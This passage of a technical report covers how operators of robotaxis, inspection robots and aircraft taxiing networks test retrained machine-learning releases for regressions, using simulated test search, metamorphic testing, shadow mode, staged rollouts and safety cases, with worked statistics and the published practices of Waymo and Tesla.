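MazraehKhatiri also adapted Surrealist to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. In a pilot study, the tool generated tests against an experimental navigation program, A, and then ran an improved program, B, on the same tests. It also generated a new set against B.

| Program | Tests generated against | Number of tests | Completed the mission | Stopped by its safety system |
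|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% |

The search chose the 429 tests because they were hard for A, which favours any program with different weaknesses, so B's much better result may overstate its advantage. A fairer comparison would also run A on the tests generated against B, which the pilot did not do. The totals also don't show whether B regressed, since some of its roughly 124 failures on those tests could be cases that A passed.

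ANYbotics later used the method on failures found in operation. Physical trials of its released software had revealed two new types of failure, and its engineers generated simulated tests to reproduce them. The company keeps the results confidential.

### Scenes rebuilt from camera images

Simple boxes are enough to test how a drone plans a path around an obstacle. Testing a camera-based perception model also requires realistic images. Neural rendering fits a model to recorded images of a place and draws the place from other positions. A world model also generates how the scene develops.

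Engineers can apply step 2 to such a scene by running the old perception model on each recorded image and on a rendered image from the same position, then comparing what it detects. An overall figure is not enough, because it can be high even when the model misses many objects of one type. Suppose the model detects 1,000 objects in a recording, including 20 stop arms, and misses ten of those objects in the rendered version, eight of them stop arms. Agreement is 99% overall but only 60% for stop arms. Waabi's realism score is also an overall figure, so it could be high despite a similar gap.

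This check does not cover positions off the recorded path. Engineers can check those positions against recordings from another car that passed in the next lane, provided they did not use those recordings to build the scene.

### TaxiNet: search, diagnosis and retraining

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team found failures in a system, retrained it and tested it again. The system was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from the images of a wing camera. A controller uses this estimate to keep the aircraft on the runway's centre line. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that draws conditions from a Scenic program, runs each case in a simulator and scores how close the system came to breaking its requirement.

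The program varied the aircraft's position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. It covered general operating conditions rather than starting from a recorded event. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

The researchers plotted the scores against each parameter and found failures in the early morning, on clear afternoons and near an intersection with another runway. They suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures, because the shadow faded under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and reran the failed cases. Every run met the requirement, so the fault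 lay in the network, not the controller.

Next they retrained the network in several ways. The first three retrained versions below used new training sets of the original size. The last three started from the randomly sampled version and continued training on its data plus 20% more images.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Conditions sampled at random | 82% | 3.9% |
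| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random version, plus more general images | 85% | Not given |
| Random version, plus images from conditions where it failed | 82% | Not given |
| Random version, plus images of the intersection | 73% | Not given |

The last row shows that retraining on the latest failures can make a system worse overall. Overall success fell by nine percentage points, even though the extra images showed a real weakness and the training set still contained all the earlier data. The 86% version had a milder form of the same problem. It improved near the intersection but did worse than the two broadly trained versions along the rest of the runway.

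For the 86% result, Fremont and colleagues drew training images and test runs from closely related Scenic programs, on one runway in one flight simulator. The result shows that the network learned those conditions better, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform at another airport or with a real camera. They consider a 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system.

### A monitor learned from simulated failures

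The same kind of search can produce a runtime monitor. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, simulated 500 TaxiNet runs and trained a decision tree to predict trouble from the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. The tree predicted trouble five time steps ahead, which would leave time to switch to manual control. The researchers weighted its training to reduce missed dangers, accepting more false alarms as a result.

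The monitor mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons, which matched the shadow problem. But the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centre line. None of the monitor's inputs described skid marks. The researchers added that information over ten time steps, and the new monitor handed over control on the marked stretch and returned it afterwards.

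Fremont and colleagues had tried a tyre mark as a parameter but dropped it because its effect was negligible. A long stretch of marks did matter, although the two studies may have used different versions of the network. Engineers who rule out an attribute in one form may therefore need to test it in another. Torfah and colleagues show example runs but give no detection or false alarm rates, so their study demonstrates how to find a missing input but doesn't measure how reliable the finished monitor is.

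### Comparing releases when nobody knows the right answer

TaxiNet had a clear requirement, but on a crowded street several manoeuvres may be acceptable, and engineers may be unable to write down the correct one. They can still state how behaviour should change between two related runs. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and the mirror-image check described earlier applies one to a single image.

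Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, applied 11 relations to whole drives. In five of them the car should slow down, for instance when rain starts or a pedestrian appears ahead. In the other six, the car's steering around an obstacle should stay the same after a change such as a different obstacle size. Their tool, CoCoMagic, looks for cases where two releases break a relation to different degrees:

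difference = | max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0) |

E measures how badly a release breaks the relation, and a negative E means the release complies. In a simplified example, if the car should slow by at least 2 metres per second when a pedestrian appears, E is the shortfall.

| Release | Speed without pedestrian | Speed with pedestrian | E | Difference from old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 m/s | 4 m/s | −2 | |
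| New, version 1 | 8 m/s | 7.5 m/s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New, version 2 | 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 2 | 2 |

Version 1 is clearly worse than the old release. Version 2 passes the pedestrian just as slowly as the old release does, but it gets a higher score because it was already driving slowly. If both releases ignored the pedestrian, the difference would be zero and the search would miss the case.

CoCoMagic evolves two populations together, one of starting scenarios and one of changes to them. It scores each member by the largest difference it produces when paired with any member of the other population. The researchers compared it with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves each scenario and its change as one unit. Each method ran ten times, with 500 simulations per search. They tested InterFuser, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator, both in its original form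 and after retraining on additional data.

| Method | Average difference found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | 1.55 | 7.4 hours |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 1.01 | 9.0 hours |
| Random search | 1.11 | 8.9 hours |

CoCoMagic also found distinct cases faster. The ordinary algorithm found more only when the researchers accepted mild differences and required the cases to be very unlike one another. In one of CoCoMagic's cases, rain started and a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing. The original model stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

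The researchers then tested the effect of keeping the search close to conditions met in use. They sampled about 800 scenes from InterFuser's own drives, started the search from them and penalised cases that were too far from them. The average distance from the sampled scenes fell by 47%, but the search found 34% fewer distinct cases, and their average severity fell from 1.41 to 0.91. The milder cases may still matter more to an operator, because its cars are more likely to meet them. But the 800 scenes came from simulated drives, so the experiment did not test the method on recordings from real roads.

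CoCoMagic also summarises its findings as rules. One describes steady traffic on the left and fixed obstacles ahead or to the right, where the retrained model did moderately better. Such rules can suggest attributes to add to a taxonomy, but they are rough guides because their predictions of the difference between the models were off by 0.71 on average, about half the size of a typical difference.

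### When a difference is a regression

A difference between releases is a reason to investigate. Before calling it a regression, engineers need to rule out several other explanations.

| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The simulator varies from run to run | Rerun both releases with new random seeds |
| Both manoeuvres are acceptable | Judge each by clearance, speed and traffic law |
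| The relation does not fit the case | Compare what the cars did, as well as how much they changed |
| The simulator drew or moved something wrongly | Replay a similar real recording, or stage the case on a track |
| The old release passed by luck | Change the case slightly and see whether it still passes |

Random variation is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose the old release has no crashes in five runs and the new one has two in five. If both releases had the same crash rate, both crashes would occur in the new release's runs by chance 22% of the time. If the new release had eight crashes in 20 runs and the old one had none in 20, that probability would be 0.2%.

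A search makes the problem worse because it selects extreme results, some of which are extreme by chance. Yousefizadeh and colleagues reran a case twice when its first violation score exceeded 0.2, then took the median of the three scores. This removes many results that were extreme by chance, but it never reruns a case whose real violation happened to look mild the first time. Engineers should confirm the final list with seeds that the search did not use.

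The track check also shows whether generated failures occur on a physical car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* takes scenarios from simulation into the real world for this reason. Only a few cases can be run on a track, so it makes sense to choose some where the releases differ in simulation and some where they agree. Testing only the differences would leave out regressions that the simulator missed.

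### Tests that change during operation

The tests described so far run before release, but a system that reconfigures itself in use may need tests that change with it. *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Fredericks and Cheng, 2015) presents Proteus, a framework for adapting tests as the system changes. Fredericks and Cheng tried it on a simulated network of 15 to 30 servers that copy data to one another while links fail and messages go missing.

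Proteus has a test plan for each configuration of the network. When the configuration changes, it runs all the relevant tests, then stops repeating those that passed and adjusts those whose expected values no longer fit. To decide which need adjusting, it calculates each test's relevance:

relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + allowance|

Suppose a test expects a server to have 100 gigabytes of space and the allowance is also 100. A damaged disk leaves 40, so the relevance is 1 − 60/200 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.75, and the test fails. Proteus then uses a separate measure to check whether the system is meeting its goal. If the system is meeting its goal, Proteus treats the test as out of date and searches for a better expected value. If not, the failure is real and the network has to reconfigure.

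In 50 trials, Proteus ran significantly fewer tests than a fixed plan, and fewer of its results conflicted with the system's goals. Testing raised the simulation's running time from 13.8 to 23.0 seconds but did not significantly change memory use or the network's behaviour. Fredericks and Cheng measured whether tests stayed relevant but did not measure whether they found more faults.

Adjusting a test to match what the system now does could also hide a regression. Proteus limits this risk by never adjusting tests of safety and other fixed requirements, which made up 7 of the 36 tests in the trial. For a robotaxi, these would include a test that it stays stopped beside a school bus with its stop arm extended. A test of journey time could be adjusted, because the expected time could change with the season.

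Research on such methods has since become its own field. Silva, Bertolino and Pelliccione (2022), in *Self-adaptive Testing in the Field*, sorted the approaches by features such as what adapts, what triggers the change and what resources it requires. Their later, fuller review of the same title adds a reference architecture and draws on expert feedback. Language models were still rarely used in this work by the end of 2025, when *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) found only one directly related study.

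Testing inside a working system is unsuitable for dangerous conditions, because a robotaxi trying out a new response to children crossing could injure them. An alternative is to collect data in use and run the tests elsewhere. Silva, Caldas and colleagues (2025) did this for networks of medical sensors worn on the body in *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data*. They used field data to model how a patient's state changes from one moment to the next, then tested the sensors in-house with simulated patients. Tests that adapted to the sensors and the simulated patient were more effective than fixed ones in all three scenarios they tried.

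### Training and testing compete for the same recordings

A recording of a new failure is useful for both retraining and testing. Once an operator trains on it, passing a test built from it shows that the new release has learned that event, and rerunning the test on later releases shows whether they have forgotten it. However, the recording no longer provides independent evidence of how the system will handle the next event of the same kind.

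Splitting recordings at random does not solve this, because one event often produces many similar clips. Suppose each event has five clips and a random 80% of all clips go into training. For any clip in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is then 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴). If the retrained car handles 98% of clips from events it has trained on and 80% of clips from new events, a random split will give a success rate close to 98%. Putting all the clips from an event in the same set would give the correct rate of 80%.

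Places can leak as well. A car may learn that it should stop at one particular intersection without learning to recognise a dark signal. A safer rule separates events, places and dates:

1. Label every clip with its event. All clips from one power cut belong together, whichever cars recorded them.
2. Choose some places to hold out, and a cut-off date.
3. Assign the clips as in the table below, then remove from the tests any clip whose event also appears in the training data.
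4. Keep every simulated variant with the recording it came from.
5. Search for near-duplicates across the split by comparing feature vectors, look at the closest pairs and remove real duplicates from the tests.

| | Training places | Held-out places |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off date | Training | Test of new places |
| After the cut-off date | Test of new events in familiar places | Main test: new events in new places |

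The rule also applies to the tools. If engineers fit a world model to the held-out events and then generate training scenes with it, the held-out events have indirectly entered the training data. The same happens if they use those events to design a new safety rule.

This separation leaves few events for the main test. If 80% of the events come from training places and, independently, 80% come before the cut-off, then 500 events provide 320 for training and 20 for the main test. Even if the system passed all 20, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 14%. The other two tests have 80 events each, but they are less demanding.

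With only ten recorded events of a kind, such as ten hidden school buses, even this division is impractical. Engineers could retrain ten times, leaving out a different event each time and testing on it. The results would estimate how well their retraining method prepares a system for a hidden bus it has not trained on. The version they release would probably train on all ten events, so they could not test it on a new recorded event until the fleet encountered an eleventh.

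### How a test set wears out

Held-out tests lose their independence with repeated use, even if no clip enters the training data. Suppose a team tries 20 candidate releases on the same 300 tests, and each candidate has a true success rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average by chance, and the team will release it with an inflated estimate of its performance. Real candidates resemble one another, which reduces this overestimate, but engineers increase it when they study the failed tests before building the next candidate.

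The rule of three can allow for repeated attempts. Its upper bound of 1% after 300 passes holds for one release chosen in advance. To keep the same 95% confidence over 20 attempts, each attempt may have only a 0.25% chance of misleading the team:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 / 20, so p ≈ 6/n

The bound doubles to 2%. This correction works if the team learns only whether each candidate passed or failed the whole set, and stops at the first pass. If engineers see which tests failed, they can adapt to those tests in ways the formula does not cover.

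An operator can use one test set freely during development and reserve another for the final release decision, logging each run of the reserved set. Once that set has been used too often, the operator can add it to the training data and build a new final test from events the fleet recorded after the next release's training data was finalized, since that release has not been trained on them.

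## What operators and test engineers report about their practice

Operators rarely publish how they decide that a retrained system is ready for the road. Waymo has published the most. Tesla has released partial accounts over several years, some to investors and some to support an application to regulators. These documents are good evidence of the procedures the companies intend to follow, but weaker evidence of how well those procedures work.

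### How Waymo approves a release

According to its post *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo carries out a readiness review before any "major advancement", which includes safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The post does not define which updates count as safety-relevant. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all of whom work at Waymo, describe the review in more detail in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). They list twelve criteria, some of which cover processes such as cybersecurity. Five of these criteria bear most directly on a retrained system.

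| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an alert human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers and with earlier releases |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter, compared with targets |
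| High-severity scenarios | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how quickly new scenarios of this kind turn up |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and stranded cars, with targets that depend on the size of the deployment |

Waymo's recall filings do not report successes per encounter. Waymo evidently tracks this figure and the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up, which is similar to the quantity the Good–Turing method estimates, but the paper gives no values for either.

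Reviewers combine tests of the candidate release with driving data from earlier releases that is still relevant to its behaviour. They use judgement rather than a formula to give the older data partial weight, which can depend on how much the software has changed. Favarò and colleagues hold that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number, so the final assessment is qualitative.

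The owner of each method writes a report on the candidate, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target once a candidate has missed it. Failing one criterion does not automatically block a deployment, although single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

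Waymo's school bus filing partly corroborates this account. It shows the Safety Board making decisions and a corrected release reaching the fleet in stages. It also shows the limits of the process, because the faulty release came out in August 2025, three months after the paper. The paper sets no targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was too lenient or looked at the wrong things.

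Waymo reports that it also trains its driving model between reviews, using rewards and penalties in simulation. This inner loop is in addition to the one that starts with flagged driving on the road. Engineers first train a large "teacher" model, then train a smaller "student" to reproduce its abilities on the car's computer. A fix that works in the teacher may be lost in the student, so tests on the student matter most.

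### What Tesla has published

Tesla drivers must supervise the driving software at all times, so Tesla's evidence, unlike Waymo's, reflects the driver and the system together. But Tesla can collect data from far more cars than Waymo.

Tesla engineers had written 221 triggers that selected which images cars sent back, according to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed of a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI. The engineers ran new models silently in customers' cars, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained. They repeated this loop seven times for one release, and its data grew to a million ten-second videos. Tests and training examples drawn from the same errors may overlap, and the summary does not mention any step to keep them separate.

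Karpathy also gave an example of retraining for a single condition, which *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts. Engineers noticed that the software's detections flickered when leaves partly hid a stop sign. They trained a rough detector for such signs on the images they had and sent it to the fleet, and the cars returned tens of thousands of new examples for retraining. The account gives no error rate from before or after the retraining.

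Tesla's vice-president for AI software said in 2024 that events recorded by customers' cars had prompted a series of closed-course tests, and that such tests were one of more than ten validation methods, according to Teslarati's *Tesla highlights FSD safety edge case test videos*. Tesla showed videos of some of the tests. Each video documents one run, and viewers cannot use the videos to check the other validation methods.

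Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of its supervised driving system, compares collision rates by type of road, year and quarter. Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and a new release can change that choice. The share of miles driven on highways fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, which Tesla attributes to a major release at the end of 2024. A simple comparison of collision rates before and after that release would therefore mix the effect of the new software with the effect of a change in where people used it.

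The dossier also reports over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla says it had not trained the system on these routes, so they are the closest these documents come to held-out conditions. A test failed if the safety driver had to take over. There were no safety-critical events, but the drivers' interventions may have prevented some.

The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the cars drove the same six routes 611 times. One group of daytime results contains 97 highway entries, 291 bus-lane tests and 582 stop-sign tests. All three are multiples of 97, which suggests a single route with three bus lanes and six stop signs. The car failed 58 of those 291 bus-lane tests, but none of the 252 in another group. Across all bus-lane tests, Tesla gives a pass rate of 92.9%, with a 95% interval of 91.3% to 94.1%. That interval treats every test as independent,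 so the pass rate in a seventh city could easily fall outside it.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it checked the data collection itself and did not rely only on the manufacturer. This makes misreporting less likely, but controls for weather and traffic are still missing.

### Running a new model silently

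In silent running, often called shadow mode, a new model receives live sensor data but has no control over the car. Tesla (2019) told shareholders that it was running a feature for stopping at stop signs and traffic lights in this way, and comparing it with what drivers did in tens of millions of instances. The letter does not say how often the two disagreed, or which was right. A typical sequence would be:

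1. Install the new model beside the one in use, with its outputs disconnected from the steering and brakes.
2. Feed both models the same sensor data, and record what each would do.
3. Save a clip when the new model disagrees with the old one, or with a human driver, by more than a set amount.
4. Judge who was right. A driver who rolls through a stop sign will disagree with a model that would have stopped correctly.
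5. Use the new model's errors as tests or as training data, and repeat with the next version.

Running a new release in the background, without control of the car, works well for testing perception. Whether a model detects a dark traffic signal depends little on who is driving, and customers' cars will pass more dark signals than any test crew could arrange. This method can also catch the start of a bad decision. If the new release would set off beside a stopped school bus while the old release waits, the log records the disagreement without putting a child at risk.

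As with replaying a recording, engineers can learn only from the first moments of a disagreement between the models, because they can't see what would have happened next. If the new model would brake at a dark signal but the old one, which is in control, drives through, they don't learn whether the new model would have stopped in time.

Tests that compare a new model with the old one while the old one drives can miss small errors entirely. A new model might steer slightly left, for example, enough to move the car 10 centimetres a second. The old model keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every comparison starts from there and the difference looks harmless. If the new model were driving, the car could be half a metre off centre after five seconds, where the model may steer even worse.

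Engineers can learn some of what would have happened with the new model driving by continuing a saved clip in closed-loop simulation, where the new model takes over at the point where it disagreed with the active driver. The result is only as accurate as the simulator. Silent running also covers only the places where the active driver goes, so if the old release stays off freeways, the new one gets no silent freeway miles.

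### Releasing in stages

At some point the new model has to drive. A staged release proceeds in five steps:

1. Before the release, decide which cars get it first, how far they may drive and which results will stop the rollout.
2. Install it on a small share of the fleet and keep the previous version ready to restore.
3. Count failures and near misses, along with how often the cars met the relevant conditions.
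4. Compare the counts with the limits set in step 1, and examine serious events one by one.
5. Expand, hold or go back.

Favarò and colleagues describe four controls that Waymo can set when it approves a release: the operating conditions it covers, the pace of the rollout, the fleet's maximum mileage and how that mileage is divided between cities. Waymo might allow fewer miles in a city where the rain is less predictable. Tesla's Dutch rollout also began with a small group of members of its early-access programme, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla begins first European FSD rollout in the Netherlands after RDW approval*.

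Releasing an update first to early-access members, or in a city where the software is mature, is a sensible way to limit harm, but it weakens the comparison with other cars. Those members may be more attentive than other drivers, and the software will fail less often in that city. To learn what the update changed, an operator should assign it at random to some of the cars in each city and compare them with the rest over the same weeks.

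### How long a doubled failure rate can stay hidden

Take an event that occurs once per million miles under the old release, and an update that doubles the rate. Over ten million miles, the operator should expect 10 events at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The actual count varies by chance. If events are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

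P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up the probabilities for 16 or more events gives 4.9% when the expected number, λ, is 10, and 84% when λ is 20. An alarm set at 16 events therefore has just under a 5% chance of sounding when nothing has changed, and misses the doubling about one time in six. An alarm set at 15 would miss the doubling less often but raise the chance of a false alarm to 8.3%.

The table assumes a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Each alarm is set at the lowest count that keeps false alarms below 5%.

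| Miles on the update | Alarm at | False alarm | Doubling caught | Time with the whole fleet | Time with a tenth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 5 events | 2.4% | 22% | 6 days | 8 weeks |
| 5 million | 10 events | 3.2% | 54% | 2.5 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 10 million | 16 events | 4.9% | 84% | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |

An operator that replaces its software every eight weeks and limits each update to a tenth of its cars would never get past the table's first row. Some operators release software much more often. The driverless truck operator Kodiak makes about 30 releases a day, according to MLOps Community's summary of a talk by the company. At that rate, even a fleet driving two million miles a week would log under 10,000 miles on each version.

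Detecting a fault takes the same number of miles whether the update goes first to a tenth of the fleet or to all of it. At the doubled rate, the sixteenth event comes after eight million miles on average, which takes the whole fleet four weeks to drive and a tenth of it forty. Either way, the update has caused about eight extra events by then. A small first stage does reduce the number of extra events between the alarm and the repair. If engineers need a week to restore the old version, a doubled rate causes two more extra events with the update on the whole fleet, and 0.2 with it on a tenth.

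Staged release has a much larger benefit for severe faults. If the update makes the event a hundred times as common, the sixteenth event comes after about 160,000 miles, which the whole fleet drives in half a day and a tenth of the fleet drives in less than six days. During the week it takes to restore the old version, the whole fleet would have about 200 more events, and a tenth of it would have about 20. Staged release therefore protects well against large regressions but is a poor way to detect small ones.

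A slow rollout also allows avoidable events when the update is an improvement. If the update halves the event rate, each week with nine-tenths of the fleet on the old release results in 0.9 events that a full rollout would have avoided, or about 45 over the fifty weeks needed to collect ten million miles. An operator cannot know in advance whether the update is an improvement, so the right pace depends on the evidence from before the release. A strong result on held-out conditions justifies a faster rollout.

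Operators can shorten the wait by counting more common events. An event that happens once per 10,000 miles, such as hard braking, produces the same counts in 100,000 miles, which a tenth of the fleet drives in half a week. But a release that passes stopped school buses may brake hard no more often than the previous one, so to catch that problem the operator has to count violations per stopped bus. Tracking many such measures makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. Stricter alarm thresholds solve this, but they take longer to detect a real change.

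The calculation also assumes that the old rate is known and stays constant. If bad weather alone raises it by 30%, the chance of a false alarm at 16 events rises from 5% to 24%. Comparing cars with and without the update in the same weeks removes most of this error, although the count from the cars without it adds some uncertainty.

### What test engineers say they need

Research on testing self-driving cars concentrates on finding difficult scenarios, but engineers at one carmaker were more concerned about knowing when they had tested enough. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at the company. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them for importance and urgency on a five-point scale.

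| Question, shortened | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How does an end-to-end design change the way to test? | 4.4 |
| How can we argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How do we show that a simulator is credible? | 4.2 |
| How can safety evidence be reused across rapid retraining and updates? | 3.8 |
| How do we cover enough scenarios, including rare ones? | 2.8 |

The researchers then searched for papers on the two top questions and judged 17 of 1,389 relevant. Sixteen of these dealt with ways of testing end-to-end systems, and all focused on generating critical scenarios. Only one addressed completeness. One of the sixteen covered CoCoMagic, the tool that searches for scenarios in which two releases behave differently. The practitioners' first reaction was that it could support their regression testing.

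The ratings come from five people at one company, so their order could easily change. If one person changed one answer by one point, the average for that question would move by 0.2. The engineers may have rated covering rare scenarios low because they thought it less urgent, or because they already had a method for it. The mismatch between the questions and the literature is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on the exact ratings.

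*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 industry sources such as blogs and white papers. It found that research on monitoring, too, often overlooks the challenges practitioners face, and that automated monitors teams can adapt to their own systems are scarce. One obstacle is that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so teams watch for changes in its inputs or outputs instead of measuring errors. The review covers machine learning in general, so its findings apply only loosely to vehicles.

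Robot developers also depart from research by preferring physical trials to simulation. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, cite earlier studies that attribute this preference to simulators not reproducing the real world well enough. They wrote 20 guidelines, 8 for developers and 12 for testers, based on a literature review and a search of open-source robot software. They then collected 55 answers in total to two questionnaires on whether the guidelines were clear, useful and applicable. These answers are opinions and do not show that teams who follow the guidelines find more faults.

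Caldas and colleagues also classify testing by where it runs. Engineers can bring field data into a simulator, test a separate copy of the software in the field, or test the working copy itself. Silent running resembles the second type, and staged release resembles the third. Operators use all three because each lacks something that another provides. A simulator can show the consequences of the software's actions, a silent copy runs in real conditions, and only the working copy does both.

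Waymo's review also differs from the research on negative flips. For its collision avoidance criterion, Waymo scores groups of scenarios against the benchmark driver, so a group's score can rise even if the system performs worse in some of its scenarios. Waymo does compare predicted collisions with those of earlier releases, and an informal report covers changes in other measures between releases. Waymo may also compare individual cases but not have published this. Grouping is practical because single simulated runs are noisy, and reviewers who stopped at every flip might never approve a release.

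### Commercial interest and rejected releases

Waymo and Tesla each stood to gain from what they published. Waymo published a post about its learning loops in December 2025, after incidents that had killed pets, and *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presented it as an attempt to build trust. When Waymo published its ten lessons in 2026, one of its executives also told Axios that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems. Tesla, which uses such a system, wrote its dossier to win an approval. The companies' descriptions of their procedures may still be accurate, since former employees and regulators could contradict false ones, but their choice of which results to publish deserves more suspicion.

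The most useful missing information is about the candidates that operators rejected before release. Consider two imaginary operators, each with 50 releases and two recalls. The first built 60 candidates, 12 with serious regressions, and its tests stopped ten of those 12. The second built 50 candidates, two with serious regressions, and its tests stopped neither. Their public records are identical, but the first operator's tests catch 83% of serious regressions and the second's catch none. An operator could show how well its tests work by publishing how many candidates it rejected, at which step, and how many releases it withdrew after they had passed.

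## How the results enter a safety case and what regulators require

A test result supports a release only if an argument connects it to a claim about driving on real streets. A safety case sets out that argument, so engineers can also use it to work out how much of their evidence still holds after retraining.

### A worked fragment for one release and one condition

Suppose an operator has retrained its robotaxis on recordings of dark traffic signals and wants to replace release 8 with release 9. The numbers are invented. In its safety case, the operator claims that release 9 mishandles dark signals at most five times per million intersections crossed, averaged over a year.

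The first step is to estimate how often the fleet meets dark signals. In eleven months of the past year, 100 in every million intersections had dark signals, and in one month with power cuts, 2,000 did. If the fleet drives equally far each month, the average is (11 × 100 + 2,000) / 12, or about 258 per million. Release 9 can therefore fail at no more than 5/258, or 1.9%, of dark signals.

Engineers then test release 9 on 300 held-out encounters, five from each of 60 separate power cuts and signal faults, and it passes them all. With a correlation of 0.1 between encounters from the same event, the 300 are equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 214 independent encounters. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/214, or 1.4%, on the failure rate per encounter. This corresponds to at most 3.6 failures per million intersections, which is below the limit of five.

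Release 8 failed 15 of the same 300 encounters. On 5,000 older scenarios, release 9 had 12 negative flips. Running release 8 twice produced 11 negative flips. None of release 9's 12 flips recurred when engineers repeated the runs.

| Part of the argument | Content for release 9 | After the next retraining | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test oracle | Stop, give way, move off within ten seconds of the way clearing | Still holds | A change in traffic law |
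| Exposure | 258 dark signals per million intersections | Still holds if the routes stay the same | A yearly average above 357 |
| Runtime monitor | Flags at least 75% of failures, judging by outside reports | Check again | Outside reports of many failures that the monitor missed |
| Held-out tests | No failures in 300 encounters | Run again | A repeatable failure, or a test event that turns up in the training data |
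| Comparison with release 8 | No more flips than chance produces | Run again, with release 9 as the old release | A serious flip that recurs |
| Simulator | Agrees with track tests of release 9 | Check wherever the new release drives differently | A track test that contradicts the simulation |

Retraining invalidates the parts of the safety case that describe the system, but not those that describe the streets. Engineers can also use the 300 recordings to test release 10 if they keep the recordings out of training.

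The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and it is the largest remaining source of doubt. If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 encounters provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 3%, and the claim fails at 7.7 failures per million. The operator could estimate the correlation from release 8's 15 failures, or collect encounters from more events. The operator could also use conservative Bayesian inference to give release 8's mileage some weight, but only after allowing for the chance that release 9 is worse.

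### Deciding in advance what would withdraw the claim

The last column of the table follows a method from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. Before deployment, engineers ask what could happen in operation to defeat each part of the safety case. For each answer, they specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers a review. They monitor bug reports and maintenance records as well as sensors. In the paper's example of a pedestrian detector, one trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. Another is finding that a car is running an unapproved version of the software.

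Chance alone often moves small counts by more than 10%, so the 10% margin makes sense only over distances long enough to produce hundreds of misses.

For the dark signals, the operator could count flagged failures in each 1,000 encounters. A release exactly at the 1.9% limit would fail about 19 times, and the monitor would flag about 15 of those failures. If the operator withdrew the claim at 15 flagged failures, a release at the limit would stay below that number about half the time. If the operator also opened a review at eight, that release would trigger one 98% of the time. A much better release, failing at 0.5% of dark signals, would trigger a review by chance about 4% of the time. These figures assume independent failures, and a cluster of failures during one bad power cut could trigger a review more easily.

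In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, when a trigger is reached, engineers trace which other claims depend on the same evidence. They then either write a rebuttal into the safety case or restrict the system. The method allows engineers to argue that the failure happened in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. An operator should have to support that rebuttal with exposure counts, because a signal going dark can seem like a freak event but will happen again when the power next fails. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate the method on a simplified example and leave its evaluation in operation to later work.

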